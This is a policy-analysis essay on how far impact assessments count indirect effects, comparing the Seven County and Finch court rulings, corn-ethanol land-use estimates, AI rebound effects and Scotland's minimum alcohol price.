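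Farber's more damaging objection is that the reasoning is inconsistent. The Board followed the chain from the railway to an oil boom when it counted the economic benefits. He adds that if the Board had refused permission, owners of oil rights could have sued, because courts would readily have accepted that the refusal caused their losses. It is hard to see why the same chain should justify counting the profits from drilling but not the pollution. Farber would have agencies discuss an effect whenever it would be unreasonable to ignore it in the final decision. This would at least make them treat costs and benefits alike, although people would still disagree about what is unreasonable to ignore.

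Lawyers differ over how much the ruling changed. Richard Lazarus of Harvard, quoted in KSJD's *Supreme Court limits environmental reviews of infrastructure projects* (2025), called it a major cutback and a new categorical rule against considering upstream and downstream effects. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* concludes that it "breaks little new ground". Lazarus seems right that the ruling sharply limits courts' power to order an agency to study such effects. But the majority wrote that agencies need not study them. It did not forbid agencies from doing so, or fault the Board for having estimated the emissions.

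### Justice Sotomayor's control test

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, agreed with the result for a narrower reason. In her view, an agency has to consider an effect only if the agency could lawfully change or reject the project because of it. This rule, which can be called the control test, limits the assessment to information the agency could act on.

In *Public Citizen*, the President had decided to let Mexican lorries operate in the United States once a federal agency had set up an application system for them. The system would therefore lead to more traffic and more exhaust fumes. But the agency could not lawfully withhold its rules to keep the lorries out, so it did not have to assess the fumes.

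Sotomayor found the Board in a similar position. The law presumes that the Board will approve new railways. For the procedure the applicants used, it lists fifteen policies for the Board to consider, none of which concerns how customers use the goods. The Board also could not approve the line on condition that it carry less oil, because a railway must serve all customers. On this view, the appeals court erred by reading too much power into "public convenience and necessity". Even the environmental groups conceded at the hearing that the Board had understood its powers correctly.

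The two opinions would lead to different results in other cases. Suppose an agency has the power to refuse a gas pipeline because of emissions from the power station it would supply. The majority would let the agency leave out those emissions because the power station is a separate project. Under Sotomayor's test, the agency could not justify leaving them out by claiming it lacked authority. It could still omit them as too remote, but a court would ask whether that judgement was arbitrary. She noted that the greater an agency's power to prevent environmental harm, the greater its duty to consider that harm.

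### Horse Hill and the inevitability test

The British case began with an application to keep two oil wells at Horse Hill, drill four more, and produce oil for about twenty years. Regulations based on an EU directive require an assessment of a project's likely "direct and indirect significant effects" on the climate, among other things. Surrey County Council at first told the developer to include the warming effect of the oil it would produce, but later accepted an assessment limited to emissions from the site (*R (Finch) v Surrey County Council*, UK Supreme Court, 2024). The council granted permission in September 2019, and Sarah Finch challenged the decision on behalf of a local campaign group.

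Finch lost in the High Court, which held that emissions from burning the oil were outside the legal scope of the assessment. She lost again in the Court of Appeal, which treated the question as one for the council's judgement. According to a commentary from Durham University, the Court of Appeal thought the refining stages, which the developer did not control, might break the causal chain. Finch then won in the UK Supreme Court, where all five justices rejected the idea that this was a matter of judgement. If one council could count the emissions from burning oil as an effect of extracting it while another left them out, the same law would have two meanings. The US Supreme Court majority accepted this kind of variation when it told courts to let each agency draw a "manageable line".

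The justices then split three to two. Lord Leggatt's majority judgment relied on both sides' agreement that the oil would inevitably be refined and burnt as fuel. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary* (2024), nobody disputed that the emissions would be significant or that an established method could estimate them. The directive contains no geographical limit, and a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is released. Refining does not change the oil's basic nature or intended use. The majority concluded that the emissions were effects of the project, so the council had acted unlawfully by leaving them out.

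The High Court judge had worried that this reasoning would require a steelworks to assess the emissions of every car and aircraft containing its steel. Lord Leggatt answered that the use of steel is much harder to predict than the use of oil from a well. Steel has many possible uses, so an assessor may have no basis for estimating which ones will follow. A council could also decide that a component contributes too little to an aircraft to be treated as a cause of its emissions.

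This reasoning is often called an inevitability test, but the name can mislead. *The Downstream Effects of Finch* (Kimblin, 2025) explains that Lord Leggatt considered three ways to define a project as the cause of an effect. Under the first, the effect would not have happened without the project. Under the second, the project was both necessary and sufficient for the effect. Under the third, any intervening act was ordinary rather than extraordinary. Burning the Horse Hill oil met all three definitions, so the court did not choose between them. The ruling therefore means that inevitable effects must be included if they are significant, but it does not establish that all others may be left out. The regulations refer to "likely" effects, and the majority required evidence for them instead of conjecture. The third definition would also suit AI impact assessments.

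### What inevitability leaves open

Even if the oil is certain to be burned, world emissions may rise by less than burning it releases, because other producers might have sold more if Horse Hill had stayed closed. Lord Leggatt cited a UN Environment Programme report which found that each barrel left undeveloped in one region reduces world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels in the long term. At that rate, producing 100 barrels at Horse Hill would raise world consumption by only 20 to 60 barrels. So the causal link may be close to certain while the size of the harm, measured against what would have happened without the project, is uncertain by a factor of three.

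*Climate Change and the Threat of Inundation*, a hostile academic note on the case, disputes the evidence for that range. It traces the figures to a short box in the UN report, which rested on a seven-page article about a hypothetical cut in Californian production. It also points out that manufacturers turn some oil into plastics and fertilisers, so the agreed fact that all of it would be burnt was wrong. Both points are reasonable, but neither seems to justify leaving the emissions out, since an assessor can subtract the oil that isn't burnt and report a range for substitution.

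The note also argues that refusing permission would not have benefited the climate at all, because growth in China and India would outweigh any reduction. This confuses a small contribution with none. If every authority left out its own share for this reason, no assessment would record the cumulative harm.

Lord Sales, who dissented with Lord Richards, made a stronger argument about institutions. Central government sets national policy on fossil fuels, while a county council decides how people may use land in its area. He thought it was constitutionally inappropriate for a council to take practical control of decisions about emissions elsewhere, and that the burden on it would be disproportionate. He also thought the words "effects of the project" do not naturally cover emissions from the later use of its products.

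Lord Leggatt replied that if councils could not carry out an adequate assessment, the government should create a procedure for doing so, at national level if necessary. Leigh Day's *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council & others*, a digest by the claimant's solicitors, adds two points from the judgment. A planning authority cannot omit a harm because another regulator may reduce it, and there was no guarantee that the refining would have its own assessment. The council had to decide about the well even if Lord Sales is right, as he may well be, that Surrey was a poor place to decide national energy policy. Because it left out the emissions, it made that decision without knowing their size.

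### How later courts applied the rulings

British courts soon applied *Finch* to larger projects. In September 2024 the judge who had rejected Finch's original claim followed the Supreme Court and ruled against the approval of a coal mine at Whitehaven. In January 2025 Scotland's Court of Session found the approvals for the Rosebank and Jackdaw offshore fields unlawful because ministers had not considered emissions from burning the oil and gas. The court allowed work on the fields, but not extraction, to continue while ministers reconsidered.

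The reasoning also spread to Norway. According to Hausfeld's *No combustion without extraction*, Norway's Supreme Court had earlier held that emissions from any oil found by exploratory drilling were too uncertain to require assessment, but a district court later required an assessment for actual extraction. In May 2025 the EFTA Court, which interprets European single-market law for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, held that emissions from burning extracted oil and gas are effects of the project under the same directive.

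These were all fossil fuel cases in which somebody would almost certainly burn the product, so they did not settle how to treat effects that are only probable. Kimblin judged that the ruling had fairly limited practical consequences in the first six months, partly because an authority can assess the emissions and still give permission if policy favours the project.

The U.S. Supreme Court had reversed the D.C. Circuit in *Seven County*, and later in 2025 the D.C. Circuit applied that decision to a short gas pipeline across the Mexican border. It upheld the federal approval even though the review had not covered the much longer Texas pipeline that would feed it. The court seems to have applied the separate-project rule, although a border crossing and the pipeline that supplies it are more closely connected than a railway and a distant refinery.

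### Foreseeability, control and near-certainty compared

Foreseeability, the test the D.C. Circuit applied to the railway, is arguably the one that best matches how harm happens. Large indirect effects usually arise because other people respond to a project, and a competent assessor can often predict the response. The test is also close to the reasonable commander standard in targeting law. But almost any effect becomes foreseeable to someone with enough time and imagination, so an agency can never be sure that it has done enough. Giving less weight to doubtful effects helps the agency decide but does not shorten the study.

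The best argument for the control test is that an assessment exists to inform a decision. If the Board must approve the railway whatever the refineries emit, spending a year studying the refineries delays the line without changing the decision. The test also has a fairly clear basis in the statute that gives the agency its powers. But people outside the agency can use the information too. Legislators might want to know that a law obliges an agency to approve a railway with such large effects. If one agency assesses only the track while others license wells one at a time, perhaps nobody will assess the oil boom as a whole.

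Requiring near-certainty produces consistent answers with little work. An authority that knows the product will be burnt needs only a quantity and an emission factor, and opponents have little to dispute. But if near-certainty were the only test, an assessment would include a certain harm to 100 people and leave out a 50% chance of harming 1,000, even though the expected number of victims from the second is 500. The test would also reward developers for not studying how people use their products, because they could then say that nothing about the effects is certain.

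The choice of test explains only part of the difference between the two outcomes. A county council has wide discretion to refuse planning permission, so the Horse Hill emissions might well have counted under Sotomayor's test. Under Lord Leggatt's reasoning, the carbon in the Uinta oil would probably have counted too, although the Board would have had to estimate how much of the oil producers would have moved by truck anyway. Pollution around particular refineries would have been harder to include, since nobody knew which ones would buy the oil.

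### An imagined hiring tool

No court has applied these tests to software. Suppose a company sells most of the large employers in a region a program that scores job applications. Before the sale, ten of these employers each independently rejected 70% of suitable applicants, so the chance that all ten would reject the same person was 0.7^10, or about 3%. Afterwards, all ten use the same scores and the same cut-off. Each still rejects 70%, but they now reject the same people, so the share of suitable applicants rejected by all ten rises from 3% to 70%. Real employers would fall somewhere in between, because their decisions were never fully independent and they would not all use the program in the same way.

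Other effects come from how people respond to the tool. Applicants may pay for coaching to raise their scores, which puts poorer applicants at a disadvantage. Recruiters may become worse at judging applications on their own. Colleges might even drop courses that earn no points.

| Harm | Foreseeability | Control (seller) | Control (one employer) | Near-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the employers reject the same people | Counts | Counts | Only its own rejections count | Counts if all use the same scores and cut-off |
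| Applicants pay for coaching | Counts | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| Recruiters lose skill | Probably counts | Counts | Counts for its own staff | Does not count |
| Colleges drop courses | Doubtful | Counts unless too remote | Does not count | Does not count |

Taken literally, Sotomayor's control test would exclude very little from the seller's assessment, and only remoteness would limit it. A public agency can refuse a project only on the grounds that its statute allows, but a private company may withdraw or redesign its own product for almost any reason. Under the US majority's rule, if each employer's recruitment, each coaching business and each college counts as a separate project, the seller could assess only whether the scores are accurate and fair.

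A near-certainty standard would suit a program that only scores job applications better than a general-purpose model, because the program's use, like oil's, is known in advance. A model that can write letters, tutor children or screen applicants is closer to steel, which has many uses, and its developer could argue that no single use is certain enough to assess.

An employer could apply the control test honestly and still miss the largest harm. It can change its own cut-off, but it cannot stop nine other employers from buying the same program, and it may not know that they have. A public employer preparing an assessment under Article 27 of the EU AI Act would be in this position, whereas the seller has the list of customers.

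## Corn ethanol and the attempt to put a number on market effects

The judges in the Uinta Basin and Horse Hill cases argued over whether an indirect harm belonged in an assessment, while fuel regulators have tried to measure one. When American distilleries turn corn into ethanol for cars, less corn remains for food and animal feed, and crop prices rise. Farmers, often in other countries such as Brazil, respond to the higher prices by clearing forest or grassland to grow more, which releases carbon. They need not know that ethanol affected the price. Economists call this indirect land-use change.

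The climate benefit of corn ethanol was never large, so a fairly small effect of this kind could cancel it. A car that burns ethanol emits about as much carbon dioxide as one that burns petrol, but the corn took that carbon out of the air as it grew. A standard American model that credits ethanol for this uptake estimated emissions of 74 grams per megajoule for corn ethanol and 92 for petrol. A litre of ethanol holds about 21 megajoules of energy. The grams include other greenhouse gases, converted to the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. If land clearing adds more than 18 grams per megajoule, corn ethanol is worse for the climate than petrol.

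### From a price rise to grams of carbon dioxide

An influential early estimate came from Searchinger (2008), in *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases*. Searchinger's team started with a model of world agriculture in which supply equals demand for every crop. They added demand for 56 billion litres of ethanol a year above the level expected for 2016, then let prices change until supply and demand matched again.

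The extra ethanol used the corn from 12.8 million hectares of American cropland. Corn prices rose by 40%, soybean prices by 20% and wheat prices by 17%. Farmers did not have to replace all the lost corn, because distilling leaves a residue that replaces about a third of the animal feed, and because people bought slightly less meat and dairy at the higher prices. But American corn exports fell by 62%, and the farmers abroad who replaced them generally needed more land per tonne. The model estimated 10.8 million hectares of new cropland, including 2.8 million in Brazil and 2.2 million in the United States.

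To convert hectares into carbon, the team assumed that farmers in each region would clear the same mix of forest, savannah and grassland as in the 1990s. They assumed that clearing releases all the carbon in the plants and a quarter of the carbon in the soil, and they added the carbon that growing forests would have gone on absorbing. The average was 351 tonnes per hectare. They then spread the total over thirty years of ethanol production:

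10.8 million hectares × 351 tonnes ÷ (1.2 trillion megajoules a year × 30 years) ≈ 105 grams per megajoule

The published figure, from unrounded inputs, is 104 grams. It raises corn ethanol's emissions to 177 grams, nearly twice those of petrol. The result can also be expressed as the time ethanol needs to offset the added emissions. A hectare of corn grown for fuel saves about 1.8 tonnes a year compared with petrol, so the 12.8 million hectares would need about 165 years to offset 3.8 billion tonnes. Searchinger gives 167 years.

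### The assumptions that move the result most

The most disputed input is probably how much more corn farmers can grow on the land they already have when the price rises. Economists express this as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. A yield elasticity of 0.25 means that a 10% rise in the corn price leads farmers to get 2.5% more corn from each hectare, for example by using more fertiliser.

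A simplified calculation shows how much the estimate of land clearing depends on whether yields respond to price. Suppose that a 10% price rise increases the area under crops by 1% and reduces consumption by 0.7%, roughly in line with the estimates that the Yale economist Steven Berry considered credible. If yields do not respond, new land replaces 59% of the diverted crop (1/1.7). If yields rise by 2.5%, new land replaces only 24% (1/4.2), so the same litre of ethanol leads to less than half as much clearing.

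California's Air Resources Board had commissioned Berry to review its model, which economists at Purdue University developed. The model then used 0.25 for the response of crop yields to price. Berry (2011), in *Biofuels Policy and the Empirical Inputs to GTAP Models*, concluded that the evidence supported at most about 0.1. The 0.25 was an average from a few older studies, and he found that one of them had been misread. That study had described yields as "quite insensitive to price", and the 0.27 attributed to it combined the effect of prices with that of better technology. Berry therefore thought the model understated the harm.

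Estimates also depend on which classes of land a model includes. Some models include "cropland pasture", land that alternates between crops and grazing, and ploughing it releases much less carbon than felling a forest. In *Choices in land representation materially affect modeled biofuel carbon intensity estimates*, Plevin, Jones and colleagues (2022) varied both the economic inputs and the classes of land that farmers in the model could convert. The choice of classes was among the most influential assumptions, although analysts had paid it less attention.

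The thirty-year period is a convention. Most of the carbon is released soon after clearing, so spreading it over a hundred years would reduce Searchinger's 104 grams to about 31, and spreading it over twenty would raise the figure to about 156. The right period depends on how much weight to give near-term warming, which no measurement can settle.

The carbon estimate also assumes that people eat less when grain becomes more expensive, which reduces the need for new farmland and lowers estimated emissions. In Searchinger's model, world meat consumption fell by 0.9%, and around half of the reduction in meat and dairy reflected poorer diets in developing countries. Berry objected to counting this as a pure gain. A regulator that measures only carbon would record a benefit even though poor families go without food.

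### Estimates from 104 grams to 6

| Estimate for corn ethanol | Land covered | Grams per megajoule |
|---|---|---|
| Searchinger, 2008 | World | 104 |
| California, 2009 | World | 30 |
| US Environmental Protection Agency, 2010 | World | 26 |
| California, 2015 | World | 19.8 |
| *US biofuel production and policy*, 2020 | World | 12.3 |
| Lark and colleagues, 2022 | United States only | 29.7, or 38.7 with nitrous oxide |
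| Federal tax credit model, 2025 | World | 5.75 |

California adopted its first figure of 30 grams in 2009. The Renewable Fuels Association, the ethanol industry's trade body, soon pointed to new model runs by the Purdue economists that gave 20.8 and 13.9 grams. The lower figure allowed for future growth in yields and population. California revised its estimate in 2015. According to the California Air Resources Board (2015), the new version used more recent economic data, more detailed figures for carbon in soil and plants, and a separate land class for cropland pasture in the United States and Brazil.

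The Board also lowered its range of yield elasticities from 0.2–0.6 to 0.05–0.35, partly in line with Berry's advice. That change alone should have raised the estimate, but the estimate fell by a third, so the other revisions must have outweighed it. The new class of land is a likely reason. *US biofuel production and policy*, a 2020 modelling study, estimates about 17 hectares of new cropland per million litres of annual ethanol production, compared with 193 in Searchinger's model.

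All these figures came from simulations of what farmers would do. *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (Lark, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) examined what farmers had done. In 2007 Congress greatly increased the amount of biofuel that fuel companies must blend into petrol and diesel. The researchers compared 2008 to 2016 with an estimate of what would have happened under the smaller 2005 requirement. The expansion added 20.8 billion litres of ethanol a year and raised the corn price by 31%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 70%. It left the United States with 2.1 million more hectares of cropland than it would otherwise have had, partly because farmers returned less land to grass.

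The lost carbon came to 29.7 grams per megajoule, and nitrous oxide from additional fertiliser brought the total to 38.7. The Environmental Protection Agency had predicted that changes on American land would reduce emissions by 3.8 grams. When Lark and colleagues replaced the agency's figure with their own, corn ethanol's emissions were 24% higher than petrol's, whereas the law required them to be at least 20% lower. They regarded their result as a lower bound because it left out land clearing abroad.

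### The dispute over American grassland

Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues (2022) replied within weeks in *Comments on “Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard”*. They examined satellite images of two counties and found that many of the fields the study counted as new had been cropland less than ten years earlier. Such land has had little time to build up carbon. They thought the study might overstate soil carbon losses by a factor of two to eight, and that it counted nitrous oxide twice, because the usual totals for ethanol already include fertiliser emissions. Several of the critics worked at Purdue or at Argonne National Laboratory, which develop the rival models.

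Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Taheripour et al*, answered that they had identified the land from a government survey of fixed points and had used satellite data only for local soil conditions. They also pointed out that the Environmental Protection Agency had entered the fertiliser effect of land-use change separately, so replacing that entry did not double-count nitrous oxide. This seems to settle the double-counting question for the comparison with the agency's figures, but it does not address the totals from California and Argonne, to which the study had also applied its estimate.

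The US Department of Agriculture's *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022) made a simpler objection. Most of the converted land had been in a federal programme that pays farmers to keep fields under grass for ten to fifteen years at a time. A field returned to crops cannot lose more carbon than it gained under grass. To lose as much as the study implied, it would have had to gain 4.85 tonnes per acre each year for fifteen years, but the department's own model assumes about 0.4. Even with thirty years under grass, the required gain would be 2.42 tonnes per acre each year.

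That is a serious discrepancy, and it makes the study's soil figure look high. But the 0.4 is also a modelled value, and both sides acknowledge that few researchers have measured the carbon in such fields before and after ploughing. In a further exchange, Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022) showed in *Reply to Falconi et al* that their estimates for prices and land area were within the range of earlier work. They also saw no sign that estimates across the field were converging. The disagreement was mostly about carbon per hectare, and soil samples could narrow it at modest cost.

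The uncertainty extends to whether corn ethanol helps the climate. California's total for ethanol was 71 grams in 2019, or about 51 without the 19.8 for land-use change. Petrol's total is 93, so corn ethanol is better for the climate only if land-use change adds less than about 42 grams. Most of the estimates are below that. Lark's estimate is 29.7 grams for American land alone, so the total would exceed the limit if clearing abroad added more than about 12.

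### Scoring, limiting or leaving out

California includes an estimate of emissions from indirect land-use change in each fuel's score. Its Low Carbon Fuel Standard sets a declining target for emissions per megajoule. Suppliers of cleaner fuels earn credits, which they can sell to suppliers that miss the target. Ethanol producers argued in 2009 that the state should leave out land-use change until the methods improved. The California Air Resources Board's *Detailed Analysis for Indirect Land Use Change* replies that leaving the effect out would mean assuming it is zero, and that fuels little better than petrol would then pass as low-carbon. The Board convened a thirty-member expert group, ran its model with many combinations of inputs and adopted the average result.

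A score for indirect land use change gives companies a reason to switch to waste materials such as used cooking oil, which displace no crops. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *The social inefficiency of regulating indirect land use change due to biofuels*, estimated that adding such a score to a nationwide standard would reduce cumulative emissions by a further 1.3 to 2.6% over twenty years. They did not think this reduction justified the cost.

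An average also hides the range of estimates behind it, and every gram is worth money to somebody. Growth Energy's *Biofuels LUC Forum Comments* (2025) urged California to replace the 19.8 figure, still in force, and cited newer estimates of 6.1 and 3.9. The Renewable Fuels Association, the other ethanol trade group, complained in its *Comments on Biofuels and Land Use Change Public Forum* (2025) that the Board's forum that November had favoured critics of the industry. Both groups have an obvious interest in a low number. They are right, though, that a figure from 2015 should not stay in force simply because revising it is contentious.

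The European Union chose to limit categories of fuel. In 2015 it published provisional estimates of 12 grams for cereals and 55 for oil crops, but suppliers only had to report them. The 2018 Renewable Energy Directive instead capped the share of food-based biofuels that countries may count towards their renewable transport targets, at no more than 7% of the energy used in road and rail transport. It set a stricter limit for fuels with a high risk of indirect land-use change. Their share may not exceed the 2019 level and must fall to zero by the end of 2030. Under criteria set in 2019, a crop is high-risk if it is expanding quickly and more than 10% of the expansion takes place on carbon-rich land such as forest or peat. Only palm oil met these criteria at the time.

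This approach requires regulators to know which crops are worst but not exactly how bad they are, and the ranking is more reliable than the numbers. The drawback is a sharp cutoff, so a crop with 9% of its expansion on carbon-rich land stays in the targets while one with 11% is phased out of them, though producers can get an exemption by certifying that their fuel caused no such expansion. Corn ethanol is subject only to the general cap, so a distillery gains nothing by showing that its own effect is small.

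The US tax and spending act of July 2025, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, requires the government, starting in 2026, to exclude emissions attributed to indirect land-use change when it calculates the federal clean fuel production credit. The credit pays up to a dollar a gallon, and less as a fuel's emissions rise. Each gram of emissions per megajoule had cost producers about two cents a gallon, so removing the federal model's 5.75 grams is worth about 12 cents a gallon to a distillery that qualifies. The change would be worth about 42 cents if the model had used California's figure.

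Exclusion gives producers certainty and avoids holding them responsible for decisions that farmers elsewhere make. The separate-project rule in the Uinta Basin case reflects a similar concern. But exclusion sets the value at zero by law, whatever later research finds, and none of the worldwide estimates in the table is zero. Correcting that value would take an act of Congress, whereas a regulator can correct a poor estimate itself. The European approach seems the easiest to defend when researchers agree on the direction of a harm and roughly on which products cause most of it, but not on its size. A score is more useful when producers can improve their own figure, and a corn distillery can do little about world grain prices.

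### Efficiency and total consumption in AI

AI has a similar effect on the environment through prices. If engineers reduce the electricity a model needs to answer a request, requests become cheaper and people may make more of them. Economists call the part of the expected saving lost this way the rebound effect. Suppose better chips cut the energy per request by 40%, and lower prices lead to 30% more requests. Total electricity use falls by 22%, so a little under half of the expected saving is lost. If requests grow by more than 67%, total use rises, an outcome known as Jevons' paradox.

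*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies, of which 523 dealt with the environment. Only 11% of those 523 considered systemic effects such as rebound, while 58% examined particular applications, such as software that balances an electricity grid. Of the studies on applications, 92% judged AI's effect to be positive, compared with 53% of those on systemic effects. The review did not measure the effects themselves, and many researchers choose applications because they are meant to help the environment. Even so, the pattern resembles research on ethanol before 2008, which counted the carbon that corn absorbs but not the other land uses it displaces.

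Figures for total consumption are available, but they do not isolate the rebound. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, report that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite gains in efficiency and more renewable energy. Some of this growth would have happened without the gains, because models became more capable and companies competed to offer them. Measuring the rebound requires knowing how much computing people would have bought at the old price. Schön and colleagues therefore describe the size of systemic risks as uncertain, but they still recommend mandatory assessments of these risks before developers release models or deploy them on a large scale.

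AI can also make other industries more efficient, including polluting ones. According to an industry analysis cited in *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues, 2026), AI and other digital tools can cut the cost of producing oil and gas by 10 to 20%. Cheaper production can lower prices and raise consumption. The paper describes this mechanism without estimating its size, but an estimate may be possible here. Economists have studied for decades how oil consumption responds to price, and an assessor could use their elasticities much as Searchinger used those for grain.

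Crop researchers had long records of prices and harvests, and they still disagree about whether the yield elasticity is close to zero or 0.25. Demand for AI services has a short history in which prices, capabilities and habits all changed at once, so any single figure for the rebound would probably be less reliable than California's 19.8. A developer could still publish the break-even point without forecasting demand. If it expects a 40% gain in efficiency, it can state that 67% more requests would cancel the saving, and then report each year how much the number of requests has grown.

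## Scotland's minimum alcohol price and the accuracy of past forecasts

Few forecasts of indirect effects get a clear test. Economists still disagree about corn ethanol, for example, partly because nobody can observe a world in which American cars never burned it. A forecast about alcohol in Scotland got at least a partial test. In 2016, researchers at the University of Sheffield forecast how many deaths Scotland would avoid if it banned the sale of alcohol for less than 50 pence a unit. The minimum price took effect on 1 May 2018, and five years later a different team estimated how many deaths it had prevented. This effect is a benefit, but it is as indirect as most harms in this field, because a higher price saves lives only if people drink less.

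### From a shelf price to a death

The forecast belongs to a branch of health impact assessment. *Quantitative Health Impact Assessment* (Veerman, 2007) defines health impact assessment broadly as a set of methods for judging how a policy may affect people's health and who gains or loses. The assessor draws a pathway from the policy to the causes of ill health, and from those to illness. A new road, for example, may bring more traffic, which means more fumes and less walking, and these lead to lung and heart disease. Some assessors only mark each effect as positive or negative, while others quantify each link.

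The Sheffield forecast consisted of only the quantitative part of a full assessment, done with a policy model. The Scottish Government's *Minimum unit pricing of alcohol*, an assessment of the policy's effects on business and regulation, then drew on the results.

*Model-based appraisal of the comparative impact of Minimum Unit Pricing and taxation* (Angus, Holmes and colleagues, 2016) started with 27,611 Scottish purchases from household spending diaries. The researchers adjusted these to match sales data, then raised every price below 50 pence a unit to 50 pence. A unit is 10 millilitres of pure alcohol, so a 70-centilitre bottle of vodka at 37.5% contains about 26 units and cannot sell for less than £13.13 at that minimum. Pub prices stayed almost the same because drinks there already cost more than 50 pence a unit.

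The team next linked prices to purchases, using elasticities estimated from 227,933 purchases across Great Britain. By these estimates, when the shop price of a drink rises by 10%, people buy 12.7% less cider, 9.8% less beer, 3.8% less wine and 0.8% less spirits, though the figure for spirits was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The team also allowed for switching, since more expensive cider may lead some people to buy something else.

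These figures implied that drinking would fall by 3.5% across the Scottish population. The predicted fall was 1.2% among moderate drinkers and 7.0% among harmful drinkers (men who drink more than 50 units a week and women who drink more than 35). Harmful drinkers are about 5% of adults but drink 29% of the alcohol, and they buy more cheap alcohol. Harmful drinkers in poverty bought 62% of their units for less than 50 pence each, and their predicted fall was 15%.

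The last link ran from drinking to 43 conditions that alcohol contributes to, including liver disease, breast cancer and falls. For chronic diseases that only alcohol causes, the team assumed that risk is proportional to the amount a person drinks above a daily limit of three units for men and two for women. If a man cuts down from 9 units a day to 8.1, he drinks 10% less, but his excess over the limit falls from 6 units to 5.1, so his modelled risk falls by 15%. The team then spread the benefits over time, because injuries respond to a change in drinking at once, while some cancers take up to twenty years to respond.

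The model estimated 58 fewer deaths in the first year, 93 in the fifth and 121 in the twentieth, compared with 1,626 alcohol-related deaths per year before the policy. These estimates came without a margin of error. *The role of the Sheffield model on the minimum unit pricing*, a study of the model's place in the policy debate, describes it as essentially deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same answer. Angus and colleagues reran it with other assumptions, for example to correct for people reporting only about 60% of the alcohol sold. These reruns show how much the estimates depend on each assumption tested, but not how likely the estimates are to be right.

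### The estimate after 32 months

Wyper, Mackay and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations*, counted monthly deaths from conditions that only alcohol causes. Their data covered 76 months before the policy and 32 months after it, up to the end of 2020. They used a controlled interrupted time series, a method for detecting a break in a trend when a policy starts, with a place without the policy as a comparison.

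The researchers compared Scotland with England, which had no minimum price. They fitted a statistical model to Scotland's death rate that allowed for its trend, the seasons, pandemic restrictions and the English death rate. Anything that raised deaths in both countries, such as a recession, should then show up in the English figures. A further variable, set at 0 before May 2018 and 1 afterwards, measured the remaining change, which was 13.4% fewer deaths (95% confidence interval 8.3% to 18.4%).

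| | Sheffield forecast | Later evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol consumed or sold | 3.5% less | About 3% less (from a separate study of sales) |
| Deaths avoided per year | 58 in year 1, 93 in year 5 | 156 (interval 69 to 243) |
| As a share of deaths | 3.6% in year 1, 5.7% in year 5 | 13.4% |
| Hospital admissions avoided per year | 1,299 in year 1, 1,893 in year 5 | 411 (from 908 fewer to 86 more) |
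| As a share of admissions | 4.3% in year 1, 6.3% in year 5 | 4.1% |
| Conditions counted | 43, wholly or partly due to alcohol | Only those wholly due to alcohol |

The model's forecast for drinking was close, but the estimated reduction in deaths is about twice what it predicted. The model predicted 392 fewer deaths over the first five years, an average of 78 a year. The estimate's confidence interval extends down to 69 a year, so chance could account for the gap. However, Wyper and colleagues counted a narrower set of deaths than the forecast, which included cancers and injuries that are only partly due to alcohol. For that narrower set, the model probably underestimated the benefit by more.

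The model also correctly predicted who would benefit. Deaths fell most clearly in the most deprived 40% of areas, though the researchers treat their subgroup results as exploratory.

The model's elasticities implied that spirits sales would barely respond to the price of spirits, yet the fall in sales came mainly from spirits, cider and perry. The model could still predict a fall in spirits sales because of changes in the prices of other drinks, but an accurate total may partly reflect errors that cancelled out.

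Angus and colleagues also expected acute conditions, such as injuries and alcohol poisoning, to improve first. Wyper and colleagues found that the improvement was in chronic disease, especially liver disease. Deaths from acute causes may have risen, by an estimated 6.6%, but the uncertainty interval runs from a 14% fall to a 32% rise. These causes account for only about 5% of alcohol-specific deaths in Scotland, and the evaluation left out the falls and road accidents that the model included.

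If the rise is real, it may be because some people spent less on food to pay for more expensive alcohol, and alcohol acts faster on someone who has eaten little. Others may have switched from cider to spirits. The Sheffield model allowed for switching between drinks but not for people eating less when alcohol prices rose, so it could not have forecast harm from that.

### Objections to the estimate

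The journalist Michael Simmons argued in *The Spectator* that England is a poor comparison. Scotland's death rate from alcohol is about double England's, and between 2005 and 2012 it fell sharply while England's rose, though neither country had a minimum price. The difference in level matters little, because the method compares changes over time. The earlier divergence is a stronger objection, because it shows that the two countries' rates can diverge for other reasons. Wyper and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing England with a comparison series for diseases of the kidneys, bladder and genitals, which alcohol prices should not affect. The estimate was then 13.3%.

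According to *Salvaging minimum pricing* (2023), a post on the critic's blog Velvet Glove, Iron Fist, the fall was within the normal range. Scotland's rate had dropped by 10% in both 2007 and 2009 and by 15% in 2012. The post adds that deaths were unusually high in the months just before the policy began, so any return to normal would look like a success. Wyper and colleagues had tested a false start date six months earlier and found a fall of only 2.1%, which they took as a sign that the real date mattered. But a cluster of deaths in those six months could produce the same result, so the test doesn't rule out this explanation.

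In *Letter from Sandesh Gulhane MSP to Sir Robert Chote minimum unit pricing*, Gulhane (2023), the Conservative health spokesman, complained to the UK's statistics regulator that only one of eight publications on health had found fewer deaths and that the other seven were inconclusive. He also complained that an adviser to Public Health Scotland, which commissioned the work, had led the one publication that found fewer deaths. Alcohol Focus Scotland (2023), a charity that supports the policy, reported that a group of health experts had defended the evidence as "high-quality" in an open letter in *The Lancet*.

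Gulhane was right that the claim about deaths rests heavily on one analysis, although an inconclusive study is not evidence against an effect. The worry about independence is less serious, because the researchers published their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to try several methods and report the most flattering result. Sadie Boniface of the Institute of Alcohol Studies made a similar point to the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science.

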